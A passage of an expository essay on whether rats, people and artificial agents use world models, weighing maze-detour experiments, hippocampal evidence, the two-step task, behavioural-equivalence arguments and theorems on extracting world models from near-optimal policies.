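Both species adapted well, often reaching the goal on their first run in a new layout. An ordinary blocked-route test might have ended with that result, but de Cothi and colleagues also compared the rats and people with simulated cached-value learners, successor learners and planners. They made each learner follow the exact path that a rat or person had taken, learning as it went. At every step, they used the learner's values to calculate the probability of the move that the rat or person actually made. Combining these probabilities gives a likelihood ratio for any two learners, which is how many times more probable the observed behaviour is under one than under the other.

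Of the three learners, the successor learner best fitted the behaviour of both rats and people. The natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio against the planner was 225 for the rats and 538 for the people, and against the cached-value learner it was 842 and 1,911. These ratios are enormous, but they seem to pool all the runs, which would be 2,250 for the rats and 4,500 for the people. On average, each rat's run would then be only about 10 per cent more probable under the successor learner than under the planner, and each person's run about 13 per cent. The successor learner was the best of the three on 60 per cent of the rats' runs and 70 per cent of the people's.

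The learners then ran the mazes by themselves, with 100 copies for each rat or person. The planner reached the goal more often than either species in the first five runs of a layout. By the last five, the people had caught up with it, but the rats had not. The successor learner's paths were generally closest to those of both species. If the researchers had scored only success rates, they would have paired people with the planner, whose overall rate was nearest to theirs.

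People's paths resembled the planner's more closely in the first five runs of each layout, and became more like the successor learner's later. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning takes a lot of effort, so people fall back on stored knowledge once it works well enough. This is plausible, but the later runs also began from places that required longer, more roundabout routes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty.

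A bigger limitation is that these results only rank three candidates, and the planner was unusually good. It always knew which tile it was on, remembered every gap it had seen and found the shortest route on its map. A rat that planned with a patchy memory, or stopped searching after a few steps, might therefore look more like a successor learner. The researchers also left out Dyna-style rehearsal, because its randomness would have made the learners' values, and so the likelihoods, vary between simulations. And rats have aims that none of the learners shared. They kept to the edges of the maze more than people did, perhaps for safety, and every model fitted rats less well than people.

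The experiment gives good evidence that neither rats nor people are plain cached-value learners, but much weaker evidence that they are successor learners rather than imperfect planners.

### What recordings from the hippocampus added

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fired when the animal was in a particular place. Different cells fire in different places, so an experimenter who records enough of them can estimate where the rat is. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 that the hippocampus was the cognitive map, reviving an idea that had attracted little work since Tolman's article.

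Place cells show that a rat's current position can be read from its brain activity. This meets Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, but to take a detour, a rat also needs information about where its actions lead.

Several groups have proposed that the hippocampus stores a successor representation. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* describes a simulation in which a successor learner followed real rats' trajectories, with modelled place cells as its input. The learner's predictions came to resemble the firing of cells in the subiculum, a neighbouring region. In people, *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex* (Ekman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans and reported activity in visual cortex resembling a successor representation after participants had learned a sequence of four items. These resemblances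 show that a successor code could produce the patterns, though other codes might produce them as well.

Closing a door is a sharper test because it changes which places come next, and so should change a successor table. De Cothi and colleagues mention that, in an earlier analysis, they found little change in the place-cell map when doorways closed in a four-room maze. Replay appears to be different. When a rat rests or pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the maze, and after the layout changes, these paths appear to follow the new one. This is much closer to a readable model of what actions do. De Cothi and colleagues think replay may reflect a planner's search, but it could also be rehearsal that corrects stored values for later use. A recording of the sequence alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

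An accurate internal signal also doesn't guarantee a good choice. Muir and Taube recorded from head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way, while four rats ran a small sunburst maze. The rats took the shortcut first in only one of 16 tests, compared with two expected by chance, and made 5.5 errors on average. Yet the cells' preferred directions had shifted by less than one degree since training, so the rats' sense of direction was intact.

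Damaging the hippocampus is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. In a simplified sunburst maze, Harley found that rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training spread their choices evenly over the paths, whereas rats damaged after training still took the shortcut more often than chance. This fits the idea that rats need the hippocampus to build a map but not to use it. However, the shortcut was also one of the two paths next to the trained one. In her first experiment, 12 of 17 intact rats chose the shortcut, but in the second only 15 of 34 did, and most of the others took the path on the other side of the trained one. The damage may therefore have affected a habit of choosing neighbouring paths rather than a map.

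### Who reads the map?

Some critics think the idea of a map in the head is itself at fault, so better recordings wouldn't help. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, take their title from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't include a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients. They argue that saying a rat finds its way because it has a map in its head breaks this rule. A paper map is useful to someone who can read it, locate themselves on it and choose a route. If something in the rat's brain does all that, it already has the ability we wanted to explain, and we have to explain how it does so, and so on without end.

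Guest and Martin also object that the cognitive map explains nothing in the theory. Scientists find that activity in the hippocampus correlates with landmarks or positions, and call the activity a representation of them. But the scientists do the decoding, and a correlation does not specify any operation that the brain performs. Guest and Martin would rather treat the cognitive map as the name of an ability that needs explaining, such as the ability to return to a goal, than as the explanation.

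The planner described earlier avoids this regress because it has a procedure for using its stored links, and no step in that procedure requires understanding a map. If someone showed that rats store links and run something like this procedure, "the rat used a map" would be a real explanation.

But the objection does apply to Tolman, who described what his rats had learned but said very little about how that learning produced their movements. The behaviourist Edwin Guthrie had made much the same complaint in 1935. The objection also applies to the comparison with simulated learners. De Cothi and colleagues told each learner which tile it was on, while the rats and people had to work out their location from a black sheet or wall. Working out location is a sizeable part of navigation, and a good match between rat and learner gives no evidence about how the rat does it.

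### What the case for maps in animals rests on

Duvelle and Grieves don't think the failure of the sunburst maze threatens the idea of cognitive maps, because the case for them also rests on other behaviour, neural recordings and theory. This seems right, mainly because the different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A lamp or a habit of choosing the nearest path might explain where a rat goes in one maze, but neither would explain why its replay adjusts to a barrier that has just moved. Replay alone can't show that the rat uses what it replays, so behavioural evidence is still needed.

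Pence (2020) argues in *Four Paradigms in Comparative Psychology* that purely behavioural methods cannot settle what animal thought is like, because too many accounts fit the same actions. He thinks neuroscience can narrow down these accounts, and that it already supports the view that rats do some basic reasoning.

The first of the four claims, that rats act as if they had a model, has broad support, provided the model covers familiar routes and not unexplored shortcuts. For the third, that someone can read a model from their internal activity, place cells give good evidence about position and replay gives promising evidence about routes. The fourth claim, that the rat chooses its detour by consulting the model, is the one Tolman made in 1948, and it still has the least evidence. De Cothi and colleagues propose switching off the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex at chosen moments while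 an animal runs their maze. If a rat could still run its familiar routes but could no longer find a way round a new gap, that would support the fourth claim in a way that successful detours alone cannot.

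## Other mechanisms that can produce a detour

According to *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, learners with a model and learners without one come to behave the same way after enough practice in a stable environment. Closing the shared stretch of the three-route maze distinguishes the planner from the cached-value and successor learners, but a network or an animal may have some other mechanism that happens to make the planner's first choice. Only a different test would then distinguish it from a planner.

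### Seeing the block

In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to cues his owner gave without realising. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz) compares him to neural networks that seem to recognise objects in photographs as people do. The networks rely mostly on textures and patterns, so their accuracy can collapse after a change that no person would notice. The paper recommends that researchers design tests that control for such alternative explanations before they credit a system with an ability.

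In a maze, the obvious cue is the closed door. Suppose a designer trains a network on overhead pictures of 10,000 mazes with doors closed in different places. The network may learn a rule that turns a picture into a direction, roughly "take the corridor that runs unbroken to the goal". With that rule, it will make a perfect detour on its first attempt at a new maze, although it has stored nothing about that maze.

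Some reactive rules are even simpler. If all of a maze's walls connect to the outer wall, a person who keeps their right hand on the wall will get out whichever doors are locked, as long as a way out remains. This rule requires no map or memory of the maze, and it can produce any number of detours.

The experimenter can identify a network that relies on the image it sees by hiding the door, or by using a door that looks closed but opens. If the experimenter leads the agent through the second kind of door a few times, a planner will record where it leads and use it, whereas an agent that goes by appearances will keep walking round it. Repeated runs can reveal a wall-follower, which takes the same long route on its tenth run as on its first, even when it has passed a much shorter one every time.

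A network that fails when the door is hidden may still be able to plan. It could read the layout from the picture and work back from the goal, as the planner does with its stored links. Its failure would show that it had no stored map of this maze, but not that it cannot work out a route.

### Habits and exploration

An agent may also have a fallback habit, a stored rule for what to do when its usual route fails. If the delivery robot encountered a few locked doors during training, it may have learned to take the next corridor on the left. Animals and people seem to have such habits too, since they often chose a path beside the blocked runway in the sunburst studies.

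An agent acting on habit passes the blocked-route test whenever the habit happens to lead it to the long route. The experimenter can detect a habit of turning left by building the maze in mirror image for half of the agents. To detect a habit of switching to the farthest corridor, the experimenter also needs the version with the door between A and J closed.

Repeating the test exposes an agent that explores by picking routes at random, but it may not expose one that explores systematically. Sutton's Dyna-Q+, for example, adds a bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time. In the three-route maze, the neglected route is nearly always the long one, so if the bonus were large enough, every fresh copy of the agent would take the long route after each failure at J and pass the test.

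To tell the explorer from the planner, the experimenter can lead each agent down the long route several times just before closing the door. The explorer then takes the middle route, which it has now neglected, while the planner still takes the long route.

### A cached-value learner with a richer description of its situation

The cached-value learner described earlier stored one value for each action in each place, but it could store separate values for any situation it can distinguish. Suppose that during training the experimenter closed the door between J and K on some days and opened it on others. The learner could then keep two sets of values for the start, one for ordinary days and one for days on which it has already met the closed door. The second set would settle at 0 for the short and middle routes and 0.387 for the long one.

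On the next closed day, this learner goes to J, finds the door closed, returns to the start and takes the long route. It has made the right first choice with a hidden door, but it still has no record of where any corridor leads.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) works out what learners like this would do in the two-step task, which psychologists and neuroscientists often use to look for planning. On each trial the subject chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but on 30 per cent of trials the chosen action leads to the other state. The subject then chooses again in that state and may get a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the subject has to keep learning.

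The most informative trials are those in which a reward follows a rare transition. Suppose the subject chooses A, unexpectedly lands in b and gets a reward. A simple cached-value learner raises its value for A and tends to repeat it. A planner raises its value for b and switches to B, because B usually leads to b. When a reward follows a common transition, both learners tend to repeat their choice. The shared stretch in the maze tests for much the same difference.

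Researchers therefore plot how often a subject repeats its first choice after each combination of reward and transition. If rewards make repetition more likely after common transitions and less likely after rare ones, they usually conclude that the subject has a model. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) used the task to argue that GPT-3, an early large language model, relied on a deliberate model-based approach. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), an analysis of a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, still claims that solving the task requires an internal representation of the task's transitions.

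Simulations by Akam and colleagues make that hard to accept. Planning has almost no benefit in the original task, where their planner was rewarded on 55.7 per cent of trials and their simple cached-value learner on 55.8. They therefore also studied a reduced version, which removes the second choice and makes the common transition happen 80 per cent of the time. One of the two states gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simple learner on 59.4.

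Their "reward-as-cue" agent distinguishes four situations, based on whether the last trial ended in a or b and whether it brought a reward. It learns cached values for A and B in each situation. These values settle into a fixed rule of choosing A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and choosing B otherwise.

To see why the rule works, suppose a is currently the better state. If the last trial ended in a, there was a reward with probability 0.8, in which case the rule picks A. If it ended in b, there was no reward with probability 0.8, in which case the rule again picks A. So the agent makes the right choice on 80 per cent of trials. The right choice is rewarded 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time and the wrong one 32 per cent, so the agent's overall reward rate is 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 32, or about 61 per cent, less a little for the trials just after a swap. The agent does better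 than the simple learner and produces a strong planner-like pattern, although it never considers where A or B leads.

The effect of earlier trials distinguishes an agent whose choice depends only on the last trial from a planner, whose choices depend on a run of earlier trials with gradually fading influence.

But that analysis does little to rule out a second agent, which Akam and colleagues call "latent-state". It estimates which state is currently better, updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after every trial, and chooses A when the better state is probably a. The influence of past trials fades as it does for a planner, and in the reduced task the two agents earned about the same. Akam and colleagues could tell them apart only by fitting both to the data and comparing the probabilities each agent assigned to the choices. This worked with 100,000 simulated trials per agent, but a person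 typically does only about 200.

Another problem with the reduced task was that even the simple cached-value learner showed the planner-like pattern, for a purely statistical reason. When its values for A and B are far apart, it is likely to repeat its choice whatever happens next. That choice is also likely to be right, and right choices more often lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. These outcomes therefore tend to precede a repeated choice without causing it. The false pattern disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a term to the analysis for whether the choice was right.

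Changing the transitions themselves, so that A sometimes becomes the usual way to b, distinguishes the latent-state agent from a planner more clearly. A planner that keeps its record of the transitions up to date can adjust easily, but the latent-state agent's rule linking rewards in a to action A becomes wrong. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task with such reversals for this reason. The equivalent in the maze would be to rewire the corridors so that the long route passes through J and the middle one doesn't, let the agent explore the new layout, and then close the door. The learner with two sets of values would still take the long route, which now leads to the closed door.

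A more elaborate agent could handle this by also tracking which way the transitions currently run, but it would then have information about where its actions lead, which is what a world model is. The alternative that is hardest to rule out is therefore also the one most similar to a planner. Akam and colleagues concede that even their latent-state agent has a kind of world model, and they think the difference between model-based and model-free learning is better seen as a spectrum.

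Akam and colleagues doubt that these strategies explain most of the results from people, who usually know the structure of the task in advance and do too few trials to acquire such a habit. A demanding second task normally makes people's choices look less like a planner's, but after extensive training it no longer does. They suggest that the trained subjects may have replaced planning with a latent-state habit. If so, the same person could produce the same behaviour by planning in the first week and by habit in the fourth.

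### What the training method leaves open

Knowing how an agent learned may not be enough to tell whether it plans. A model-free method only adjusts the agent towards actions that have led to reward, but the trained agent may still contain a planner.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave a good reason to doubt this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can carry information from one step to the next. At each step, the network received its current observation and its last action and reward. They used a model-free method to adjust its connections over a long series of related problems, then froze the connections and gave it new problems.

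Once its weights were frozen, the network could no longer learn by the method that had trained it. It still adapted to new reward probabilities, so the adaptation must have come from its changing activity. In effect, training had produced a second learning procedure inside the network, which could differ greatly from the one used to train it. In one task, the network's effective learning rate was several orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 its designers had set for training.

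In the two-step task, the frozen network behaved like a planner. Its prediction errors, the differences between predicted and received reward, closely followed those of a model-based calculation (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. Wang and colleagues concluded that model-free training might produce model-based learning in both brains and networks.

It is less certain that this network planned. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, an earlier paper on the same kind of network, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) cited Akam's result and said they suspected their network was model-free but used a suitable description of the state. The 2018 paper adds an analysis of several previous trials and argues that a pattern like this rules out a model-free alternative. Such an analysis rules out the reward-as-cue agent, but Akam's latent-state agent produces results very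 similar to a planner's.

Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and compared them with a planning model and a latent-state model. The two models fitted about equally well overall, but only the latent-state model's trial-by-trial probabilities were consistent with the networks', and further training brought the networks closer to that model. This is a conference abstract, so it shouldn't carry too much weight, but it is the most direct comparison of the two models and is evidence against planning.

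Either way, the training method doesn't show which procedure the network learned. A latent-state procedure that updates beliefs by something like Bayes' rule is also quite unlike the method that trained these networks. "Model-free" describes how the designers changed the connections, and the finished network may compute something else. The range of training problems may matter more. *Learning to reinforcement learn* mentions earlier recurrent networks that trained on random mazes and learned to approximate dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes the planner's calculation. A fixed rule linking rewards to actions is enough for the two-step task, but it wouldn't work in a new maze.

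### How much a detour is worth

Other mechanisms like these make a detour weaker evidence that an agent has a map, and a likelihood ratio measures how much weaker. The numbers in this calculation are invented.

Suppose an agent with a map makes the right detour with probability 0.9, since it may sometimes plan badly, and an agent without one does so with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.15 = 6. Someone who initially thought a map was as likely as not should be 86 per cent confident that the agent has one after seeing it make the right detour.

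The "no map" hypothesis covers many mechanisms. If half of its probability belongs to a reactive policy that sees the block and makes the detour with probability 0.8, the probability of a detour without a map is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.475. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.9, and confidence that the agent has a map falls to 65 per cent.

Repeating the same test helps much less than changing it, because a reactive policy that passes once will probably pass again. The table assumes that hiding the block reduces the reactive policy's chance of passing to 0.15, that the agent with a map is equally likely to pass both versions, and that, for each kind of agent, results are independent across tests.

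| Result | Probability with a map | Probability without a map | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detour, block visible | 0.90 | 0.475 | 1.9 |
| Two detours, block visible both times | 0.81 | 0.331 | 2.4 |
| Ten detours, block visible every time | 0.35 | 0.054 | 6.5 |
| Two detours, block visible once and hidden once | 0.81 | 0.071 | 11.4 |

Ten detours round a visible block provide only slightly more evidence for a world model than a single detour seemed to provide before anyone considered the reactive policy. One detour round a visible block and one round a hidden block together provide nearly twice as much evidence as those ten.

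The result also depends on the reactive policy's share, which should be based on what is known about the agent. If a network's designers trained it on thousands of mazes with visible closures, nine-tenths might be more accurate than a half, and a single detour would then have a ratio of only 1.2. The calculation can include only rivals that somebody has thought of. Researchers had been using the two-step task for about four years when Akam and colleagues published their agents, and until then a planner-like pattern was weaker evidence than it seemed.

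### Could any behaviour settle the matter?

Three well-known arguments imply that the list of rival mechanisms can never be complete. One comes from the mathematician Edward Moore, who in 1956 studied machines with a finite number of internal states that take an input and give an output at each step. The experimenter can choose the inputs and observe the outputs, but can't see the internal states. Moore showed that such experiments can identify a machine only up to behavioural equivalence, which means they can't distinguish between machines that respond identically to every sequence of inputs.

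A machine with two states can control a lamp with one button that switches it on and off. So can a machine that cycles through four states and lights the lamp in every other one. No series of presses will distinguish them. A third machine might work normally for a thousand presses and then keep the lamp lit for ever. It isn't equivalent to the other two, but an experimenter who stops at 999 presses won't find out.

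Moore's own results supply part of the reply. If the experimenter knows the largest number of states the machine could have, and the machine can always get from any state to any other, then a finite experiment can identify it up to equivalence. Knowing a limit on the machine's memory therefore helps, since nobody who knew that the lamp had at most a hundred states would worry about the thousandth press. However, the experiment may be impractically long. If a machine misbehaves only after one particular six-digit sequence, finding that sequence could take a million attempts.

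Equivalent machines take the same actions after every possible history, so they have the same policy. Any model that can be computed from one machine's policy can therefore be computed from the others'. Moore's result is a problem for claims about a machine's internal structure, but not for claims about its policy.

The psychologist John Anderson made a related argument in 1978, when his colleagues were disputing whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. For any theory that combines a way of storing information with a process that uses it, a second theory can store the same information in a different form and translate it back before use. If the translation loses nothing, both theories predict exactly the same behaviour.

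For example, an agent could store only the successor table. Before each choice, it could invert the table to recover the single steps, remove the closed door, and plan. It would make the same choices as the planner in every version of the three-route maze, even though it stores something different in memory.

The delay before a choice is one way to tell them apart. Inverting the table by standard methods takes a number of operations that grows roughly with the cube of the number of places, about 5,000 for the 17 places in the maze and a billion for a building with 1,000. Following stored links is far quicker, so a delay that grew steeply with the size of the maze would be evidence for the inverted table. This test works less well for many artificial networks, because they do the same amount of computation at every step, whatever the problem. Anderson thought that physiological evidence might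 settle the question if behaviour could not.

His argument also undermines behavioural tests less than it first appears to. The translation must preserve all the information, so an agent that behaves like the planner because of such a translation must have the same information about where actions lead. Both agents therefore have a map and use it, though their behaviour doesn't show what format it is in.

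In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation for an hour because its programmers had stored every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives its next line. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. A maze version would need no map because it would store the right move for every possible history, like the table-controlled robot in the first section.

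Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, reply that science deals with what is physically possible. They argue that no machine could have the infinite memory a lookup table needs, and that the table could be detected by its slowness because finding an answer would take for ever. They are right that memory is the obstacle, but they overstate the case. An hour's conversation has a finite number of versions, so the memory needed is also finite, and a well-organised table can be quick to search even when it is huge. The size is still prohibitive. A grid of 100 squares has 180 places where a wall could stand between neighbours, which gives 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, possible layouts, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

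But the three-route maze has only 18 links between places. A table with a row for every combination of closures would need 262,144 rows, which would fit on a phone, and a table for single closures would need only 18. Limits on memory rule out Block's machine when the tests could have come from a vast range of layouts, but not when the agent has only ever been in one small maze.

They also don't rule out short rules that work in many places. The wall-follower can handle more mazes than any table could hold, with almost no memory. Only varied tests exclude such a rule, because each variation removes something the rule might depend on, such as the sight of the door or the direction of the long route. Block could answer that a large enough table would also pass all those tests. If he is arguing that intelligence can't be defined as a disposition to behave in certain ways, the mere possibility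 of such a machine is enough. That possibility is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence about a robot that exists.

### Which claim survives

The first claim, that the agent acts as if it had a model, is the easiest to support. A sound detour supports it for the kinds of closure that the experimenter has tried. On its own the claim is weak, because almost anything acts as if it had beliefs of some sort. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system in their mathematical framework has at least one interpretation in which it acts optimally towards some goal, given some beliefs. The interpretation may be trivial. For example, if no action can affect the supposed goal, every action is optimal. The same behaviour also usually has many interpretations, and the beliefs in them need not match the real environment. Saying that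 the robot acts as if it had a map of the building is therefore informative only if it predicts what the robot will do at the next locked door.

The second claim is that someone can compute a model from the policy. Moore, Anderson and Block do not refute this claim either, because none of their substitutes changes the policy. But a single detour shows very little of a policy, and the claim holds only if the agent succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, as in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

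Behaviour alone doesn't establish the third claim, that a model can be read from the agent's internal activity, because the agent could have a map in a form that no simple probe can read.

When most people say that an agent had a map, they mean the fourth claim, that it uses a model to choose its detour. No set of detours proves this claim, but well-chosen tests can make it much more probable. An agent that still finds its way round a hidden door after someone has changed how the corridors connect is unlikely to be relying on habit or on how the door looks. The main remaining explanations are that it plans at the moment of decision or that it does something close to planning, such as rehearsing the new layout beforehand, and both may produce the same detour.

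## When behaviour provably determines a model of the environment

An agent may pass a single blocked-route test by luck or habit. Two theorems, from 2024 and 2025, cover agents that do well across a whole family of changes or goals. They show that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can use it to compute an approximate model of the environment. This proves the second of the four claims for these agents.

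### Doing well under every change

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the earlier theorem in 2024. It concerns agents that make a single decision for a known payoff, as a doctor does in choosing a treatment. The experimenter changes the environment through a local intervention, such as fixing one variable at a chosen value or hiding one of the agent's observations, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is the expected payoff of the best choice in the changed environment minus the expected payoff of the agent's choice.

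Suppose option B pays 0.3 for certain. Option A pays 1 with probability p, but only when a hidden switch is on. The experimenter wants to know p, and tells the agent that the switch will be on with probability q. Option A is then worth q × p on average, so an agent with no regret takes A when q × p is above 0.3 and B when it is below. The experimenter raises q from zero and finds that the agent changes from B to A at q = 0.5, so 0.5 × p = 0.3 and p = 0.6.

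The agent could not have changed at the right point unless its policy somehow depended on p, even though the experimenter never tried option A and the agent never reported a probability.

The test is less exact for an agent with a little regret. If its regret can be as high as 0.03, the agent may switch at any q where the two options differ by at most 0.03, so a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.54 and 0.66. If p is below 0.3, the agent never takes A, and the experimenter needs another comparison.

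The calculation also requires knowing what the agent wants. If it valued option B at 0.2, the same behaviour would mean that p was 0.4. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

As Levine presents the theorem, the behaviour of an agent with low regret under every local intervention determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff. The model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. Its error is zero for an agent with no regret and grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The theorem holds for almost all environments of this kind, except where there are coincidences such as two effects that cancel exactly. The proof repeats the switching-point calculation,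 mixing pairs of interventions in different proportions.

A thermostat fails this test. Levine imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which would make it cool the room further whenever the temperature dropped. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to track what each mechanism did.

The 2024 theorem does not cover mazes, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Turning north changes the delivery robot's location and therefore what it can do next.

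### Doing well at many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers long sequences of actions. Here the experimenter changes the agent's goal instead of the environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

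A goal in this theorem is a set of states to reach, or of actions to take in particular states, either now, at the next step or eventually. The experimenter can combine goals into sequences and offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A policy that takes its task in this form is called goal-conditioned.

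The language can describe something close to a blocked route. For example, "Reach the post room without first going through the fire door" is a goal of depth 2. The robot learns of this restriction from its instructions rather than by discovering a locked door.

Richens and colleagues measure regret here as a proportion, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

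### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the door from the lobby to the north corridor is stiff and opens on 70 per cent of pushes. Somebody who can query the robot's policy, but has never tried the door, wants to find that number. They give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times; or
- turn right first, then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

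The robot comes back to the lobby between pushes. Its first turn serves only to show which alternative it has chosen. It can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the more probable alternative. The extraction algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Choose a state, an action and a possible outcome, here the lobby, pushing and the door opening.
2. Set the either-or goal with k = 0 and record the robot's first action.
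3. Raise k by one and set the goal again from the same starting point, until the robot changes to "at most k".
4. Divide the value of k at the change by the number of tries to get an estimate of the probability.
5. Repeat for every other combination of state, action and outcome.

The following table shows the choices around the point where the robot should change.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best choice | Could an agent with δ = 0.5 choose the other? |
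|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 | no |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 | yes |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 | yes |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 | no |

A robot with no regret changes at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, since it would change at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. If δ is 0.5, the robot may change anywhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate may be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. (The algorithm that Richens and colleagues print subtracts a half from k before dividing, which matters little when there are many tries.)

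### How accurate the model is

Each try counts as two sub-goals, getting to the door and pushing it, then obtaining the outcome. With the first turn, ten tries make a goal of depth 21. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the greatest depth at which the agent still meets the limit on regret. For the stiff door, with n = 21 and δ = 0.5, the error can't exceed 0.205. Getting the guaranteed error down to 0.01 takes 4,200 tries, or a depth of 8,401.

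Greater depth can make up for poor performance. The bound applies even to an agent that succeeds only 1 per cent as often as the best possible agent, though guaranteeing an error of 0.01 for the door would then take 210,000 tries. When δ is small and n is large, a finer analysis gives an error that shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is zero when an outcome is certain or impossible. An experimenter who knew that each corridor in a maze always leads to the same place could therefore check each possible link with a single either-or goal. Only one alternative could succeed, and any agent with δ below 1 would have to choose it.

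Rare events are much harder to recover. With 100 tries, even a perfect agent bets on "never" for any outcome with a probability below about 0.007, so the estimated probability is zero. A robot could be flawless at goals of that depth and have learned nothing about a lift failure that happens once in a thousand trips. Richens and colleagues accept that such agents need only learn the more common transitions.

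No comparable result holds for agents that only try to bring about the right next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, an agent choosing between two doors should pick the one that opens more often, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract even a rough bound on any single transition probability from such an agent's policy.

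### Trying the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

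Deeper goals hardly reduced the error, which still averaged 0.031 for the most experienced agents at depth 600. This error probably reflects what the agents had learned, since the algorithm seems to have recovered their information, including their mistakes. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of about 0.2 from 100 tries typically leaves an error of about 0.03.

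These agents were also designed to have models. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to make its choices, which were all the algorithm could use. The experiment is therefore a positive control. It doesn't show how well the method works on a network that wasn't designed to have a model, which is the more interesting case.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see

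Many agents choose partly at random, and few can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, δ must be below 0.5. A robot that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would succeed exactly half the time, whatever k was. That is at least half the best possible success rate, yet the experimenter would learn nothing about the door from the robot's choices. When δ is below 0.5, the experimenter can look for the k at which the robot starts to favour "at most k". The guaranteed error still shrinks as 1/√n but is somewhat larger. For the stiff door, with 1,000 tries and δ = 0.2, it rises from 0.016 to 0.022.

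The extension to agents with limited sight applies even when every state looks the same. Suppose the robot's camera is broken. Because the goal has no time limit, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the stiff door ten times. The number of openings has the same distribution as before, though the robot could achieve the goal without ever finding out. Its only important decision is its first turn, for which it needs the probability that the door opens but no information about where it is.

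Cifuentes points out that this works only because the goals refer to the building's real states. If the goals referred to what the camera shows, a robot with a broken camera could do as well as possible without any information about the door. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false.

The broken camera helps show that the goals in the proof are close to bets on single probabilities, and the only skill they require is choosing the better bet. Richens and colleagues stress that their proof uses only a small set of simple goals, which makes the theorem stronger. But it also means that ordinary competence may not be enough for the theorem to apply. A robot could reliably reach every room in the building and still choose badly when told to have a door open at most seven times in ten.

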